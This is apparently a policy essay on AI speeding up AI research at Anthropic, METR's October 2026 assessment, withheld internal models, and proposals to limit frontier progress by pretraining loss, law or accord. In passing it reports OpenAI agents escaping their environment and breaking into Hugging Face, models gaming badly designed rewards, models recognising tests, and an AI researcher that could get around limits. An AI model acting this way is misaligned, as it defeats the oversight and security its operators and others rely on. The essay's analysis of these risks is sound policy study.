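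In September Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate excludes work that Claude only helped with. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The share also doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, but Claude also helps with much of the rest.

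In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The tasks that people still lead are probably harder to automate, so the last half of the research may take longer to automate than the first.

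### What staff say about their own speed

The fourfold figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The poll was informal and voluntary, and was held on Anthropic's chat system. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

People also mean different things by productivity. Someone may finish a task four times as fast with AI, but it may be a task they would not otherwise have bothered to do. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically thought AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated such gains. When METR (2026) reviewed a previous Anthropic staff survey, it objected to the small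 sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and concluded that the survey was weak evidence about risk.

By October, the self-reported gains were much higher. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If they were right, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would be almost three times as fast. METR was at the company that month measuring the actual pace.

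### METR's assessment of October 2026

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute and algorithms. They also interviewed about 15 key people.

METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

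METR was confident that training compute, which was still growing but no faster than before, had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. At that share, AI would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. In Greenblatt's formula, this corresponds to a nearly fourfold labour gain, well below the 12-fold gain that staff reported but far above his guess in the spring.

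The estimate could be wrong in either direction. METR notes that the index favours tasks that a program can check, where models improve fastest. It also notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI, which probably mattered a lot in late 2025. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated practical gains.

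Anthropic had been more cautious three months earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), citing the company's August risk report, reported that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The difference between this and METR's result is larger than it looks, because METR's result is about overall progress, which should speed up less than research does.

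METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

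Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If that was the reason, Anthropic believes that rivals could copy at least part of what drives its speed-up, and that its lead depends partly on secrecy.

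The assessment is good evidence that the loop has started at one company, but it can't show that the company's lead is growing, because METR did not study its competitors, which also use AI for research. In spring 2026 Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI was making research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is still roughly true, the loop is increasing both companies' lead over everyone else without giving either an advantage over the other.

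### Models that never go on sale

A developer can keep its best model for its own researchers. Anthropic's August risk report, which covers events up to 15 July, describes a model called Model 2 that the company planned to use only internally. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about six weeks of progress at the company's older pace of 13.6 points a year.

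Model 2 was further ahead on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, scoring 62.8% compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came out later than Mythos Preview but scored lower, so the test can't be measuring general ability alone. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work, or may have held it back because it was dangerous or would help competitors.

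The Indian Express reports that METR's assessment covered Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included these newer models, which were not on sale.

Public comparisons therefore probably understate the leaders' advantage over open-weight developers. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, outsiders compared it with Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's researchers already had Model 2. Comparisons between the leading companies could be wrong in either direction, because OpenAI and Google may also have unreleased models. Withholding a model prevents rivals from distilling it or using it in their own research.

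### Two forecasts, and what would test them

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

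Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts are partly compatible, since AI could match the best AI researchers years before it can do every job. How much they conflict depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. A proof needs little besides thought, and a program can check it. An idea for training a better model may work in a small experiment but fail in a large one, and finding out takes chips and time. Patel's argument from mathematics is therefore good evidence about the labour in Greenblatt's formula but much weaker evidence about the compute. METR's doubling supports Patel somewhat because it concerns AI development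 itself, though a doubling is much smaller than an explosion.

Neither forecast settles whether one company will pull away. One sign would be that the same company stayed in front and rivals took longer to match each new generation of its models, counting from the day its own staff got each model. So far, the evidence suggests this isn't happening. OpenAI roughly matched the early Mythos Preview about nine weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it, and in November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

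A leader whose pace of progress rose faster than its closest rival's while its share of compute stayed the same would be stronger evidence, because that would rule out the simpler explanation that it had bought more chips. The best place to look for this would be a company that had just kept a strong research model to itself for several months. If its next models improved no more than its rivals' did, either the private model added little or the rivals had something as good.

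These tests need dates and scores for unreleased models from at least two companies. METR has now collected such data at Anthropic. A similar assessment at OpenAI or Google, using the same benchmarks, would show whether Anthropic's doubling is an advantage or just the current pace across frontier companies.

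## Proposals to pace the frontier and to keep the market open

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), although competitors can use the figures to see where OpenAI stands. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a level of loss that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor their models better. In September he had written that no lab had solved those problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) connects that warning with an incident the month before, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

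On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

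Such limits work best if abilities build up gradually. Developers can then approach a limit slowly, test models just short of it and stop in time. If an ability appears suddenly, at a level nobody identified beforehand, a model may gain it while still within the limit.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, 1.04, so the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

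Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, on OpenAI code that was not in the models' training data. The next table combines figures from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. The second column assumes natural logarithms.

| Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
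|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (forecast) | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities" |

Only the last row is a forecast, and it doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive result would confirm it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

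Developers may reach that level soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate. The newer rate is based on less than a year of data, and OpenAI's test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the apparent acceleration is an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

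A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because it also accounts for improvements in training methods. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than that.

### Why a limit on loss does not cap an ability

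That disclosure came in Anthropic's reply to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found it a poor basis for a limit. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

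| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the far more capable o3. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 19 months of progress at Anthropic's older pace, and almost none of that gain shows up in the loss, because it came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 at GPT-4's level could have allowed most of the progress over that period.

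Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning training raises ability without lowering loss, and OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests. Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a model trained on a badly designed reward can learn to raise its score by any means. Anthropic's larger models also showed less misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. If larger pretraining runs make models better behaved, limiting them could make AI less safe. The evidence for this is weak, because the models differ in more than size and, as Kaplan warns, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

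Developers could also raise a model's loss on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 10^−100. Each one has a loss of about 230, which adds 0.23 to the average. A model whose average loss was otherwise 0.70 would score 0.93, worse than GPT-4, and could still do anything that doesn't require a Z. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

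Even honest developers would find it hard to compare their figures. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 90. If its developer's software divides the passage into 100 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token, but if it divides the passage into 90 longer tokens, the loss is 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but developers also train on different text, which makes some models look better on any given test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the labs' scores can't be compared directly.

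A limit could cause the sudden new abilities that some people fear, which is the most serious problem with it for them. Larsen and colleagues point out that developers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, and could apply them all at once when it ended. If loss could otherwise have kept falling by 0.156 a year, a six-month halt would make possible a sudden drop of 0.078 when it ended, as much as OpenAI's models improved in three and a half years at the older pace. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods too. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around the limit.

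Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because it would slow progress for a while and developers could improve the standard later. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures: general benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors based at the companies. This combination would cover reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss misses. But general benchmarks are averages, so they can hide a jump in one skill, and direct tests find only the abilities testers thought to look for.

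### Who would enforce a limit

Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit would be. They also don't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Pachocki had gone further in September. According to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, he wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

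Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law in an essay published a few hours before OpenAI's. The law would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei regards his proposals as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws.

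The waiting period targets the feedback loop in AI research. It would use up most or all of a short lead, such as the roughly nine weeks OpenAI took to match the early Claude Mythos Preview, but much less of a year-long lead. If every developer has to wait, the leaders could stay in the same order.

The American government has not adopted anything this strong. In August 2026 the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the industry. The accord that President Trump announced on 29 September includes neither. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and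 a committee of independent directors. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but he did not name members or describe its powers.

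Vetting before release would be more useful if abilities arrive suddenly, because testing a finished model doesn't require predicting what it can do. But the company may already be using the model internally by then. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic planned never to sell the model it calls Model 2. A government that tests only models about to go on sale would miss the ones that do the most to speed up research.

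Outsiders have even less evidence to judge by when a company slows down on its own. Anthropic says it has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The delay is probably real, as the essay concedes, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would break the law. But investors learned only that the company had moved a date, and only Anthropic can judge whether it used the time well.

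### Do such rules protect the firms already ahead?

Sceptics suspect that the leading firms are asking for rules that would keep others out. This is plausible when a rule imposes a fixed cost. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they add 1% to the costs of a developer that spends $2 billion and 20% to those of one that spends $100 million. A government can exempt smaller developers, but they would have to start paying as they approached the frontier and became serious competitors. The signatories of the White House accord have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so six large companies may end up writing rules for challengers that take no part in the meetings.

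A limit on capability has the opposite effect at first, because the leaders have to wait while everyone else catches up. If open-weight developers are four months behind and keep their pace, they would reach the limit about four months after the leaders, and customers would have several similar models to choose from. When the limit rose, the richest firms would regain the advantage, since they would have the most compute and probably the most unused methods.

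However, the companies would run some legal risk if they agreed on such a limit among themselves. Agreements between competitors to hold back their products are generally suspect under antitrust law, since firms could use them to avoid the cost of competing. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards are needed so that careful developers don't lose out to careless ones. That may be a good defence, but a law would give companies much more certainty and would also bind those who didn't want to join. Amodei's proposal is stronger than OpenAI's in both respects.

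An American law would not bind foreign competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They follow it in ways that include distillation, copying proven methods and buying the same training problems. Slower American progress would therefore slow Chinese developers too, at least partly.

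ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on research from delays in release. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months and Chinese developers kept improving at the same speed, the gap between American and Chinese models on sale would shrink to almost nothing. If Chinese developers could progress only by following released models, they would be delayed by six months as well. The gap on sale would then stay the same, and they would fall a further six months behind the models American companies had in private. The actual effect would probably be between these extremes.

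With compute growing fivefold a year, a developer that halves its compute falls back 5.2 months on the compute trend. If bigger training runs account for about a third of AI progress, as Greenblatt assumes, its lead would at first shrink by less than two months of overall progress. The loss would grow with time because experiments need compute too.

### Competition remedies in two futures

Korinek and Vipra propose that governments review mergers, widen access to the leading models, and make it easier to share data and switch providers. Authorities have tried some of these measures. In September 2025 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and barred it from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority cleared Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's staff, and in March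 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was shutting other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

These cases deal with data, distribution and partnerships, which matter most if progress is gradual and several firms have similar models. Suppose a leader charges a customer $100 and an equally good competitor charges $60, but switching costs the customer $50. The customer stays with the leader. If a rule on portable data and standard interfaces cuts the switching cost to $10, the leader has to lower its price to about $70 to keep the customer. Merger review also matters most under these conditions, because buying a competitor removes a real alternative.

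If one firm suddenly gains an ability that no other firm has, making it easier to switch providers won't help customers who need that ability. Sharing data may not help competitors much either, because records of the leader's conversations with customers would not include the practice problems from which models learn hacking or mathematics.

Wider access would deal with this case more directly, but a duty to sell to everyone would not lower the price a sole seller can charge. A price cap would, though it would also reduce the reward for developing the ability. If competitors could buy access too, they could train on the model's answers and catch up sooner. That would help competition, but it would also give the leader a reason to resist.

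The main weakness of competition law in this second future is that it is slow. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, almost five years before Mehta's order. Leads at the frontier have lasted weeks or months, so a case brought after one company pulled ahead would usually end long after the others had caught up. Authorities could respond faster with rules made in advance, such as a requirement that companies offering restricted access apply the same published criteria to every applicant. Korinek and Vipra's remedies are much better suited to an advantage that lasts for years, which also does the most damage.

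### The dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026, the month Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a dispute arose in the United States over whether to ban Chinese models. Supporters of restrictions can point to the security agencies' later allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on data extracted from Claude. They can also argue that a model may contain hidden flaws and that American companies shouldn't depend on a foreign supplier. Running the downloaded weights on one's own computers keeps data from going to China but doesn't rule out hidden flaws, which are hard to find in a model with trillions of parameters.

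If progress is gradual, a ban would remove one of the main restraints on the leaders' prices. Customers who only want a low price could still use a cheap American closed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those who need open weights would lose much more, because the best American open model is almost twice as far behind the closed frontier as the best Chinese one. A ban would give American developers of open models more customers and perhaps more money to catch up, but until they caught up, those customers would have worse models.

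The ban on Americans downloading Chinese models does nothing while only one American company's models have a dangerous new ability. Once Chinese models have it too, law-abiding defenders in the United States would lose access to them, while criminals and foreign governments could still download copies. Restricting what Chinese developers can learn from American models might delay Chinese models from gaining the ability, but the download ban would not.

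### Open release and shared research

The aims of safety and competition conflict most directly over open release. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. That protects customers, but it applies equally to dangerous models, and users can remove a model's safeguards with further training. Those who put safety first would keep dangerous models closed, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Supporters of open models answer that a company then decides which defenders deserve protection, and that small projects tend to come last, as curl's developers found with Mythos Preview.

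The length of the lag affects which side has the better argument. If open models are four to seven months behind in hacking, as AISI estimated, restricted access gives defenders roughly that long to find and fix flaws. Keeping one American model closed for longer gains little once a Chinese model of the same quality is free to download. Restricting a sudden ability that followers can't soon match gives defenders more time, but it also lets the company keep its power for longer. A fixed date for wider access, which the company could postpone only if an outside body agreed, would limit that power without forcing an immediate release.

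Research raises a similar conflict. DeepSeek's published method helped other developers build reasoning models and helped outsiders study how they work. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping rivals. OpenAI accepted that it would help rivals when it published its loss figures, since nobody can set a common limit with secret data. Kaplan's proposal for auditors based at the companies is a compromise, since it would show the evidence to outsiders but not to competitors. The public would have to trust the auditors, and universities and smaller developers still wouldn't get the methods they need to compete.
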